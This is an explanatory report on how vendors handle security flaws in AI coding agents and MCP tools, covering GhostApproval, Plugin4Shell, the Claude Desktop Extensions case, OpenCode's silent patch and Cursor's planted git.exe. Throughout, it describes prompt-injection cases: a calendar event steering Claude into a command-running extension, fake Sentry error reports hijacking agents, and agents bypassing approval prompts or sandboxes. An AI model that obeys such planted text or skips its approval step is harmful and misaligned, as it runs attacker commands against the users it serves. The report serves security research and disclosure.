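One of the identifiers, CVE-2026-50549, is also Wiz's identifier for GhostApproval in Cursor. The description in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) fits Cato's finding better, because it concerns a failed path check after which the agent writes without approval, whereas in Wiz's test the user clicked to accept. The description therefore omits that Cursor's approval screen had named the wrong file. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, did not appear until 25 June, 84 days after the fix.

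### The refusal over Claude Desktop Extensions

Anthropic's other refusal concerned extensions for Claude's desktop application. Each extension packages an MCP server that installs with one click and runs with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. The browser security company LayerX reported that Claude could carry instructions from a harmless extension to a powerful one. In its demonstration, a user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained an attacker's instructions, and Claude passed them to another extension that could run commands.

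Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic again said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic described the extensions as local development tools that run with permissions granted by the user. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the victim has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

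This refusal is easier to defend than the one Wiz received. No prompt misinformed the user, who had installed a tool for running commands and had turned off the confirmation step that might have stopped the attack. The problem would also be difficult to fix, because the product's purpose is to let Claude combine extensions, and a strict barrier between calendars and commands would block many things users want.

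Even so, Anthropic's advice does not address the attack. A user could check both extensions thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still be vulnerable, because the hostile text arrives in a calendar event. The comparison with third-party software accounts for the risk from the people who wrote the extensions, but not from the people who can send an invitation.

LayerX overstated the danger. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* counts more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions as affected. Those figures are upper limits at best, because an attack needs a suitable combination of extensions and permissions on one computer. LayerX also gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0. The CVSS 3 formula produces that score only when the victim doesn't have to do anything, but in this case the victim had to ask Claude to act on the calendar.

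Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher behind the report, called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who must secure each part of an AI tool. Cloud companies have long published such models. For Claude's extensions, Anthropic might be responsible for what Claude passes between extensions, and users for which extensions they install and which prompts they switch off.

### When is a refusal reasonable?

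A vendor has a good case for rejecting a report when the attacker gains only the access the user knowingly granted. If a developer tells an agent to run every command without asking and then uses it on a stranger's code, no safeguard has failed. Vendors also need to limit which reports they accept, because almost any useful agent can do damage if its user gives it enough access.

A vendor has a much weaker case for rejecting a report when the product has a safeguard for that situation and the safeguard fails. GhostApproval bypassed an approval prompt, and DuneSlide bypassed a sandbox. Both vendors had built these features because they expected the agent to attempt things it should not do, so they could not easily argue that such attempts were outside their threat model.

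Vendors that reject a report because the user granted trust should also specify whom the user trusted. A developer who opens a folder may trust its author, and one who installs an extension may trust its publisher, but neither has agreed to trust everyone who can later add a file, a ticket or a calendar event.

The difficulty of a repair can justify a delay, or a warning in place of a fix, but it does not show that the behaviour is safe. Google's distinction between a vulnerability and an abuse risk helps explain why some repairs are harder. Anthropic could fix the misleading prompt in Claude Code without removing a feature, while the problem with desktop extensions comes from a feature that people want.

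Threat models also change. In October 2026, Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* reported that Claude Code now ignores a project setting that would turn off permission prompts and starts in manual mode instead. Previously, a repository could turn off the prompts for the person who opened it. Anthropic has reduced what a trusted folder can do, so some attacks that depended on the user's trust may no longer work.

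### What should a vendor publish when it refuses?

Anthropic at least gave Wiz its reasons within a day. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge Wiz's report, and Augment had not sent its promised update by the time Wiz published. But Claude Code's users could not read Anthropic's reasons until Wiz published them, 143 days after Anthropic sent them.

A vendor that rejects a report as outside its threat model should add the exclusion to its public policy, in terms specific enough for the next finder to apply. The November researcher said that Anthropic's public programme rules on HackerOne contained no exclusion for symbolic links. Finders who learn of an exclusion only after reporting have wasted their work and have reason to suspect that the vendor invented it to dismiss their report.

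Even if a vendor does not call the behaviour a vulnerability, it should also give users a notice that describes the risk and what they are expected to do about it. For the VS Code extension, the researcher advised users to check where a path really leads before approving an edit. Anthropic could have published that advice without agreeing that the behaviour was a vulnerability. Its bug bounty already has a category for reports that lead the company to document a risk.

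If the vendor later changes the behaviour, it should name the version that contains the change. For Amazon Q, AWS identified the corrected release, explained that most installations would update themselves, and told everyone else what to install. Anthropic could have prevented most of the argument about version 2.1.32 with one similar, dated line in its changelog.

Rejecting a report should also end the embargo, because a vendor that plans no fix doesn't need time to prepare one. Anthropic's bounty policy requires the company's written permission for publication, and Anthropic could give that permission in the same message that rejects the report.

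## Who should fix a flaw that many tools share?

When a flaw affects one product, the finder has to persuade one vendor and agree on one publication date. If several tools share the flaw, the finder has to identify every affected vendor, and those vendors will finish their fixes at different times. Whenever the finder publishes, some users may have had a fix for months while others have none.

Some tools share a flaw because they contain the same code, such as the official MCP toolkits, and the maintainers of that code may be able to fix it for everyone. OX Security's complaint about MCP, published in April 2026, concerns shared code. In other cases, separate teams have made the same mistake, and each team has to fix its own product. Plugin4Shell, published in September 2026, is a mistake that four vendors made separately.

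### Why these flaws are harder to report

Finders often do not know where to report a flaw that affects several products. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers asked them where to report flaws that affected several AI developers. The researchers often had to use several reporting systems, each with its own form and expectations. Someone with limited time may fill in only one form.

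The vendor that receives the report is unlikely to pass it on to competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers do this, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a problem in one system does not usually check whether other vendors have the same structural weakness.

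A vendor that fixes a shared flaw first can put its rivals' users at risk. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of its software may be able to work out what changed and look for the same flaw in other tools. The finder could ask all the vendors to hold their fixes until everyone can release together, but then every user stays exposed until the slowest vendor is ready.

Finders tend to publish before every vendor has fixed the flaw. Three of six vendors had fixed GhostApproval, a symbolic-link flaw, when Wiz published it, although ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that attackers had used it. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that four of eight flaws across seven coding agents were unpatched at publication.

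### The dispute over how MCP starts programs

An AI application can reach an MCP server over a network or run one on the same computer. In the local mode, known as STDIO, the application starts the server as an ordinary program and exchanges text with it. The official toolkits start whatever program is listed in the configuration entry, whether or not it is an MCP server.

This is unremarkable when the owner of the computer writes the configuration. It becomes dangerous when somebody else can. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* sets out four ways that could happen:

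- Some AI frameworks have a web interface where a stranger can enter a configuration without logging in.
- Some products, such as Flowise, restrict which commands a configuration may contain, but OX got around the restrictions.
- Prompt injection can lead the agent in a code editor to change the editor's own MCP configuration.
- An attacker can publish a malicious server in a public directory and wait for people to install it. OX says that nine of the 11 directories it tried accepted its test entry.

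OX also says it ran commands on six live production platforms. It regards all of this as one flaw in MCP's design, because developers who build on the Python, TypeScript, Java or Rust toolkits inherit the behaviour, possibly without knowing it.

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the toolkits. OX says Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". Anthropic reportedly said that the way local mode runs programs was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking the input. It did not object when OX said it intended to publish. OX is the only source for Anthropic's position here, but the account is consistent with the company's replies about GhostApproval and desktop extensions.

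OX then worked through the affected projects one at a time, making more than 30 disclosures. It says these led to at least ten CVE identifiers. Its results table lists ten products, and only LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had a patch at publication. Six others, including the code editor Windsurf, are listed only as "reported", and Upsonic is listed as "warning". The table gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, probably by mistake, so it contains nine different ones.

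### How large was the exposure?

OX's headline figures are 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX does not explain in its announcement how it arrived at any of them, and it is easy to read too much into them.

The number of downloads can far exceed the number of users, because automated build systems can download the same package many times a day and developers download it again when they update. A program that includes an MCP toolkit is vulnerable only if an attacker has some way to influence the configuration. The figure of "up to" 200,000 servers is an upper limit, and a server that is reachable from the internet may not let visitors choose which program it starts.

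The announcement is also inconsistent about code editors. It lists Windsurf and Cursor under attacks that need no click from the user, then describes Windsurf as the only editor where this was true. An attack on Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code or Gemini CLI, which OX also calls vulnerable, therefore requires the user to do something first.

OX has a commercial reason to describe the problem as widespread, because its product now detects this coding pattern. Its findings about individual products are better evidence than its totals. Those findings alone show that at least nine or ten separate projects let an unauthorized person choose what MCP would run.

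### Should the fix go into MCP or into each product?

Anthropic's argument is strongest for the web applications. Most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and people don't normally blame the language when a website lets strangers choose which program to start. In Langchain-Chatchat, one of the products in OX's table, an attacker without an account could supply a configuration through the interface. Its developers could have required a login, or refused configurations from users altogether, without changing MCP.

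The best argument for fixing the flaw in the toolkit is that so many teams made the same error. Carelessness probably explains why a single project would pass unchecked input to a toolkit, but if ten projects do it, the toolkit probably makes the mistake easy. Its maintainers are also best placed to warn developers, because everyone who uses local mode relies on their code.

OX proposes that the official toolkits either start only programs declared in a manifest, a file that states in advance what may run, or check each command against a list of permitted ones. OX says either change would instantly protect every project built on the toolkits.

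A new version of the toolkit protects a project only after the project's developers adopt it and its users install the resulting update. Projects that had not responded to OX's reports might also be slow to adopt the new version.

OX's own findings are also evidence against the list of permitted commands. Upsonic already had such a list, and OX bypassed it using permitted commands that can fetch and run other packages. Allowing those commands lets almost anything run, but developers often use them to start MCP servers, so blocking them would break many ordinary setups. A manifest would be stricter, but only if the attacker cannot edit it, which is not a safe assumption in a code editor whose agent can change files.

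Each product's developers have to control who can write its MCP configuration, because only they know which users to trust. OX similarly advises application developers to block outside input from the configuration, or to let it select only from commands prepared in advance. The toolkits could make this easier by offering a separate function for user-supplied configurations, which would accept only prepared commands. Existing applications would keep working, and new developers could find a safe option in the documentation.

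Leaving the fix to each product has a drawback that gaps in the current CVE records make worse. Of the five coding tools that OX calls vulnerable, only Windsurf has an identifier in OX's table. Most of the other identifiers there belong to smaller open-source projects. In *It's not a bug, it's spec*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, Kwon says that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue identifiers for their own tools because changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon replies that this permission usually amounts to having installed the editor. This is one person's account, and it goes further than OX, which says that most editors require some user action. But if Kwon is right about the refusals, a company that scans its software for known flaws will get an alert about LiteLLM but not about the editors its developers use every day.

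A similar argument arose over Sentry, which collects error reports from running software. Researchers at Tenet showed that a fake error report could hijack a coding agent when a developer asked the agent to investigate it. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and declined to change the underlying behaviour. Instead, Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific string.

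Sentry has a point, because error reports routinely contain text from outsiders and Sentry cannot know what an agent will do with it. Filtering out one string is still a weak defence, since an attacker can write a different one. In Tenet's tests, agents told to ignore untrusted data ran the code anyway. The fix therefore falls to the makers of the agents, who decide what an agent may run after reading an error report. Sentry could at least warn its customers of the risk.

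### Plugin4Shell: one mistake in four coding agents

Three researchers at AIR, a company that sells security products for agent add-ons, found Plugin4Shell in May 2026 and published it on 17 September. The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, but it did not come from a shared toolkit.

Plugins for these agents come from marketplaces, which are essentially catalogues of download locations. A reviewer can check one version of a plugin's code and "pin" the catalogue entry to that version with its 40-character identifier. The agent should then install only the reviewed code, even if the plugin's author later changes the repository.

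AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents asked Git, the version-control system, for the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would still treat it as the pinned version. Gemini CLI requested the code slightly differently and had a variant of the same problem. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) says the fix is a single line that compares the code received with the pin and stops if they do not match.

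The vendors' responses had little in common. The table combines AIR's account with the vendor pages that Digital Matters checked on 27 September for *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Coding agent | When AIR published, 17 September | What Digital Matters found by 27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June | Release dated 16 June, with no mention of the fix in its notes |
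| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | A changelog entry that describes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google confirmed this on 4 August | Google had moved consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Anthropic had shipped the fix by the middle of the month in which AIR reported the flaw. AIR could not confirm OpenAI's fix until eight weeks later. The fix was small, so the differences between vendors probably reflect their priorities more than the difficulty of the work.

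Google's decision is understandable for a product it is retiring, but moving consumers to a new tool does not protect anyone who stays on the old one. GitHub's case is more awkward because GitHub says in its documentation for Copilot's command-line tool that later changes to a plugin's repository cannot affect a pinned installation. If AIR is right, this was false when AIR reported the flaw and still false when AIR published its findings.

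AIR told all four vendors in June and published between 11 and 15 weeks later, which is close to the usual 90 days. Google had already said it would never patch Gemini CLI, so waiting for every vendor to fix the flaw would have kept it secret indefinitely. AIR could have given Microsoft, GitHub's owner, more time, but OpenAI's changelog openly named the new check, and an attacker who read it could have guessed what to try on Copilot. Further delay would have kept the flaw hidden from Copilot's users more than from attackers.

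AIR's severity claims need some qualification. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports researchers' warnings of an immediate risk to businesses, and AIR describes the attack as needing no action by the victim. But the victim must already have installed the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. That could happen if a plugin's author turned malicious, someone stole a maintainer's account or a repository changed hands. AIR had earlier reported that 925 add-ons already in use could be hijacked by taking over their repositories, which suggests that this is realistic.

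The same research and OX's work on MCP directories five months earlier both undermine AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability among AI agents. AIR also says customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected.

AIR and OX reach opposite conclusions about where a fix belongs. Git worked as designed when it supplied the attacker's code, as did MCP when it started the program named in a configuration. AIR blames the agents for not checking the result, while OX blames MCP rather than the applications that use it.

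Who should fix a shared flaw depends partly on how hard the necessary check is. An agent can compare two identifiers with complete certainty, so its developers have little excuse for leaving the comparison out. An application that tries to decide whether an arbitrary command is safe will sometimes get it wrong, so its developers have a better claim to help from the toolkit's maintainers.

A marketplace could have reduced the risk from Plugin4Shell without waiting for the agents to be fixed. AIR says a marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that block the trick, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not help Gemini CLI. The restriction is a reasonable stopgap for a company that runs its own catalogue.

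By 18 September, no vendor had published an advisory and nobody had assigned a CVE identifier, according to Digital Matters. Each vendor could assign an identifier to the flaw in its own product, but none had to act on behalf of the others.

### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to reduce the work of notifying everyone. It is an open-source reporting system, which Longpre and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They began with a survey of 12 existing systems run by AI developers, incident databases and security coordinators:

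| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Let reporters stay anonymous | 3 of 12 |
| Allow public disclosure | 9 of 12 |
| Coordinate with other organisations | 8 of 12 |
| Fields on the form | From 7 (OpenAI's bug bounty form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI) |

The figure of eight of 12 is only somewhat encouraging, because coordinating with others can mean many things and AI developers seldom share reports with competitors. Longpre and colleagues also found that only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and one of Google's, include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. This is among the most urgent facts to know about a flaw in several products, because one publication affects every vendor at once.

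Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations took part in a consultation between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 14 were academics. People who find flaws wanted a short reporting form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on.

Developers also asked for details that most forms leave out. A user can reach Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, such as Cursor, so a report that names only the model may not give the model's developer enough information to find the problem.

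FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow.

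FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The finder can download it and handle everything privately, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds the relevant organisations to the list. It delivers the report by email or directly into the recipient's system, and by default keeps no copy.

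One of those recipients is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports about ordinary software. Carnegie Mellon University says that staff from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security response team will review the reports. If a report warrants it, they will arrange disclosure with the affected vendors and with companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. Such a coordinator could have assigned Plugin4Shell a CVE identifier when none of the four vendors did.

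CERT/CC's role matters more than the form. Sending one report to six vendors does not give them a common deadline or stop one of them from publishing early. It also makes a leak more likely, because more people know about the flaw. A finder who includes a public incident database among the recipients could end the embargo by accident. For an unpatched flaw in several coding agents, it would be safer to send the report to CERT/CC first and let it contact the vendors than to select every name on the list.

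FLARE-AI would also have helped only modestly in the two disputes of 2026. AIR already knew which four vendors to contact and had told them all within a month. OX might have saved effort on its 30-odd disclosures, but many of those went to small open-source projects, which a list of prominent AI developers and agencies might not include. Longpre and colleagues have not yet addressed flaws that spread through the AI supply chain or measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes. They leave both to future work. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Carnegie Mellon's announcement describes how reports will reach CERT/CC but does not give the number received.

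Companies are also building private arrangements. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, describes one called Athena, which the software security company Chainguard launched on 15 June 2026. Its members, including Cisco, Docker and JPMorganChase, submit flaws in open-source software through an encrypted portal before disclosure. Athena removes duplicates. Whoever submits a flaw decides who may see it and how long the embargo lasts, which gives finders more control than a mass mailing does. OpenUK sees a drawback in making open-source security depend on commercial memberships. A volunteer who maintains an MCP server may be among the last to hear about a flaw in it.

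### Who decides when the vendors disagree?

Coordination works best when everyone accepts that there is a flaw. OX and Anthropic never agreed that there was one, and a shared form or an embargo could not have settled that disagreement.

The CVE system allows limited appeals. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of the Apache Software Foundation, which handles reports about its own open-source projects. A finder who disagrees with Apache can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that manages the CVE catalogue. An appeal can get a flaw a CVE number, but it cannot make anyone change the software.

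Cattell and colleagues proposed a broader process for machine-learning models. A developer would document its model's purpose and limits, and an independent panel would settle disputes about whether unexpected behaviour fell outside that description. The proposal concerns models rather than protocols, but if a similar panel judged the MCP case on the maintainers' description alone, it would side with Anthropic, because local mode is meant to start the named program.

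Under the proposal, however, common uses that the developer did not foresee can also become part of the scope. OX could then argue that web applications now routinely accept MCP configurations from users, regardless of what the designers intended. The panel would have to decide how common a risky use must become before the maintainers of the shared code are partly responsible for it.

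## What happens when a vendor fixes a flaw without telling users?

When a vendor patches a flaw silently, users who install the update are protected without knowing it, and users who put it off don't know they have a reason to hurry. Companies with many machines use software to identify urgent updates, and that software relies mostly on public vulnerability records. In 2026 Anomaly, the company that makes the open-source coding agent OpenCode, published an advisory for one serious flaw in the agent and fixed another without any notice.

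### What depends on an identifier or advisory

The first flaw became CVE-2026-22812. According to the CVE Program's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026), GitHub reserved the identifier on 9 January and published the record late on 12 January. By the next day, GitLab had added the flaw to the database its dependency scanner uses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) names the package, lists every version before 1.0.216 as affected and recommends upgrading. A scanner compares these entries with the software a company uses and raises an alert when they match.

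CISA added its own assessment on 13 January, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). It noted that a working demonstration existed and that a successful attack would give the attacker total control. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, used the record to rule the problem out. Its security team marked OpenCode as software Debian does not ship (Debian, *CVE-2026-22812*).

Many companies also set patch deadlines by severity, so a flaw that scores 8.8, as this one did, gets a much shorter deadline than a routine update. A flaw with no record has no score, so it doesn't trigger that deadline.

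An advisory can do much of this without a CVE identifier, because GitHub gives each advisory its own GHSA number. Even a complete record has limits. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said at a forum in July 2026 that inconsistent product names make it hard to match flaws to affected software, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). Developers also often install coding agents on their own computers, outside any project's list of dependencies, so a scanner that checks only those lists would miss OpenCode.

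### The unanswered report of November 2025

Before version 1.0.216, OpenCode automatically started a web server on the developer's computer and required no password to use it. Any program on the computer, or any website the developer visited, could use the server to run commands.

The finder emailed a report on 17 November 2025, using an address from the security policy of a related OpenCode repository. Nobody replied, according to OSV's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026). The OpenCode maintainer thdxr later explained on the discussion forum Hacker News that nobody monitored that address, and accepted the blame because OpenCode's main repository had no proper security policy.

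thdxr also said that the team fixed the flaw as soon as it heard of it, received hundreds of issues a day and was still learning how CVE identifiers work. The public record appeared 56 days after the first email. Another participant in the discussion suggested that when several urgent messages get no reply at all, they have probably not arrived, and the finder should try a different channel. That is good advice, but users should not have to depend on a finder's persistence.

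Anomaly handled publication better than it had handled the report. Its advisory included the finder's complaint that the company had not replied, and it told users which version to install. The same week, Anomaly published a second advisory, for a flaw in OpenCode's web interface that also let a malicious website run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) lists this second flaw.

### The silent patch of September 2026

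The later flaw affected OpenCode on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. When a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the sign-in page's web address. OpenCode passed that address to PowerShell without making it safe, so a malicious server could hide a command in it.

Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, reported this flaw privately on 29 August. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anomaly confirmed receipt about a month later and replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Anomaly nevertheless fixed the flaw on 28 September, in version 1.18.33. *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anomaly described the code change as a refactor, a reorganisation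 that should not change behaviour, and that the release notes did not mention security.

Pillar asked Anomaly to reconsider and request a CVE identifier, without success, and published its findings on 19 October. There is no sign of a later identifier or of a further public reply from Anomaly.

| | Web server flaw | Sign-in flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 17 November 2025 | 29 August 2026 |
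| Anomaly's response | None at first | Outside the threat model |
| Fixed version | 1.0.216 | 1.18.33 |
| Public CVE record | 12 January 2026 | None |
| Other notice from Anomaly | Security advisory | None |

A company with OpenCode 1.18.32 on its Windows laptops in early October would have received no scanner alert about the sign-in flaw. Its administrators would have found no reason in the release notes to treat 1.18.33 as urgent. A search of the CVE list would have turned up the January flaws, fixed long before, but not this one. The company's first warning would have come from Pillar or the press, three weeks after the fix, and someone would still have had to check the version on each machine.

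Anomaly had some grounds for its view of the risk. The attacker needed control of a server the developer had already added, and the developer had to start the sign-in. Pillar did not count starting the sign-in as user action when it proposed a severity score of 9.8.

The threat-model argument is weaker. Under Anomaly's policy, as The Hacker News quotes it, MCP servers a user configures are "outside our trust boundary". Programmers normally check anything from outside a trust boundary before using it, because it could be hostile, so the policy is a good reason to check the address. The server could also have changed hands since the developer added it.

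Anomaly had given the same answer to an earlier report. In *The repository that runs code*, Santilli describes how OpenCode ran commands from a repository's configuration file without asking. Anomaly replied that its threat model did not cover this and did not change the behaviour. Santilli respected the decision but published a warning, because many developers would not expect a settings file to run programs. In Pillar's case, Anomaly did change the behaviour. Whatever Anomaly called the problem, people on older versions still faced a risk that the new version removed, and only Anomaly could warn all of them through its release notes.

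By September, Anomaly had published several advisories, including one for a flaw in OpenCode's upgrade feature. *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) described that flaw four days before the silent patch. Inexperience therefore does not explain the silence in September, though it might have explained the silence in January.

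### Are there good reasons to stay silent?

Vendors have three main arguments for a silent patch.

An advisory directs attackers to a weakness that many users have not yet patched. That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical details for a few weeks, as Project Zero does. It is a much weaker argument for publishing nothing, particularly for open-source software, where attackers can read the fix. Calling the change a refactor may have made OpenCode's fix harder to notice, but after Pillar published the details on 19 October, an advisory would have given attackers almost no new information.

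An advisory matters less if automatic updates reach most users, but the remaining users may include companies that hold back updates for testing. Anthropic published an advisory in June 2025 for a flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions, although it had a fixed version ready. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Cve-2025-52882* (2025), the extension stores no longer offer the vulnerable versions. Users who have already updated may need the information too. The OpenCode sign-in flaw was present from version 1.0.137, and a developer who connected to a suspicious server while using an affected version might want to replace the credentials on that computer.

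**When a provider fixes a hosted service, users have nothing to install.** This is the best of the three arguments for silence, because an alert that nobody can act on wastes time, and participants at the July forum said their workloads were already hard to sustain. But users may still have to find out whether anyone saw their data. For instance, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that users received notices to revoke their keys after a breach of OpenCode's hosted Console. A provider that has checked its logs and found no misuse has a better case for silence than one that keeps no useful logs.

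Pillar had submitted its report through GitHub's advisory system with full instructions for reproducing the flaw, so Anomaly already had most of what an advisory needed. Small teams might also say they lack the time to publish one, but that would be a poor excuse in this case.

### Do the CVE rules cover hosted services and AI behaviour?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, forbid numbering authorities from refusing an identifier solely because a flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. They should publish and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires other people to act or assess their risk.

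A flaw in a hosted service can therefore qualify for a number even when customers have nothing to install. But "should" in these rules marks a recommendation, so a provider can decline to assign one without breaking a mandatory rule. OpenAI's policy is to number only flaws that outsiders report, which is narrower than the recommendation.

A refusal to assign a number can be overturned once the flaw is public. If the responsible authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a Root, must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must have another authority assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Pillar could have used this route after 19 October. This might have been slow. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that assignment queues were growing and that overloaded suppliers could be slow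 to confirm findings.

It is also unclear whether OpenCode should have its own CVE identifier, because the code that mishandled the address was in *open*, a widely used package for launching a browser. The Hacker News reports that someone had raised the risk in 2023 and that version 11 of the package fixed it, but OpenCode had stayed on an older release. Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because of the same shared code get one identifier, and a product's advisory should cite the library's number. An identifier for *open* might have been more useful than one for OpenCode, because it could have alerted every project using the old version. However, the MCP tool mcp-remote received its own identifier, CVE-2025-6514, for an almost identical flaw in 2025.

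AI behaviour is harder to classify. The rules advise against assigning identifiers to ways around defences that are "inherently imperfect", so persuading a chatbot to discuss a forbidden subject would not normally get one. A prompt injection that makes a coding agent skip its approval step probably would, because that step is a security control that is supposed to work every time.

The people who run the CVE system have not always agreed on which AI flaws deserve identifiers. In minutes from January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of its AI working group on the question. The group also drafted a playbook on prompt injection and related problems. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, the group found that most issues arise in applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. Coding agents are such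 applications.

The main vendors publish CVE identifiers for flaws in the coding agents that people install. For example, Claude Code's list of safe commands was once too broad, which could let an attacker read a file and send its contents out without the usual confirmation. Anthropic's advisory on the flaw, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), has a CVE identifier. But whether a flaw gets an identifier still depends heavily on the vendor, as the different outcomes of the GhostApproval reports showed.

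### How common are silent patches in AI projects?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often AI projects fix security flaws without announcing them. The closest research counts published flaws, so it would miss silent patches. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analyses 295 GitHub advisories about software connected with language models, published between January 2025 and January 2026. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examines AI-related entries in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025.

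This gap can make a secretive vendor look safer than an open one. Anyone who compares coding agents by number of CVE identifiers will count Anomaly's January flaws against OpenCode but miss the one it fixed in September.

The known cases of silent fixes come mostly from people who found the flaws and objected in public. Anthropic's unannounced June fix for Plugin4Shell, for instance, became public through AIR. When a vendor's own staff find a flaw, there may be no outsider to object. Researchers could estimate the number of silent fixes in open-source tools by looking for security fixes in the public code and checking whether each has an advisory. For hosted services, they would need the vendors' internal records.

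## Does going public make vendors fix flaws faster?

Publication probably speeds up fixes on average. The most direct study found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. But that study covered ordinary software from the early 2000s. The only evidence on AI developer tools comes from individual cases, and the best-known one is ambiguous because the vendor says it fixed the flaw the day before publication.

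### Cursor and the planted git.exe

Cursor runs Git when a developer opens a project. On Windows, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder. If a stranger's repository had a program named git.exe in its top folder, Cursor would run it as soon as the developer opened the repository. This happened without any involvement from the model, and Cursor didn't warn the developer.

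Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, reported the flaw and published it in full 211 days later. The table draws mainly on the timeline in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard emails a report to Cursor's security address |
| 13 January 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief blames a failed automation and invites Mindgard to the private bug bounty |
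| 16 January | The bounty programme closes the report as out of scope, then reopens it after reproducing the flaw |
| 20 January | HackerOne, which hosts the programme, confirms that Cursor has the report |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and gets none from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes |
| 15 July | Cursor responds on its forum |
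| August | Cursor announces a fix |

Mindgard argued that withholding the details no longer protected anyone and that customers needed them to judge their own risk. It had waited 121 days longer than the usual 90.

Cursor's reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), described a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories to open. Its bug bounty therefore generally excluded flaws that depend on malicious material already in the project. Cursor also said the risk was limited because the attack worked only on Windows and only with a file of that exact name. Customers who handle suspicious repositories could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

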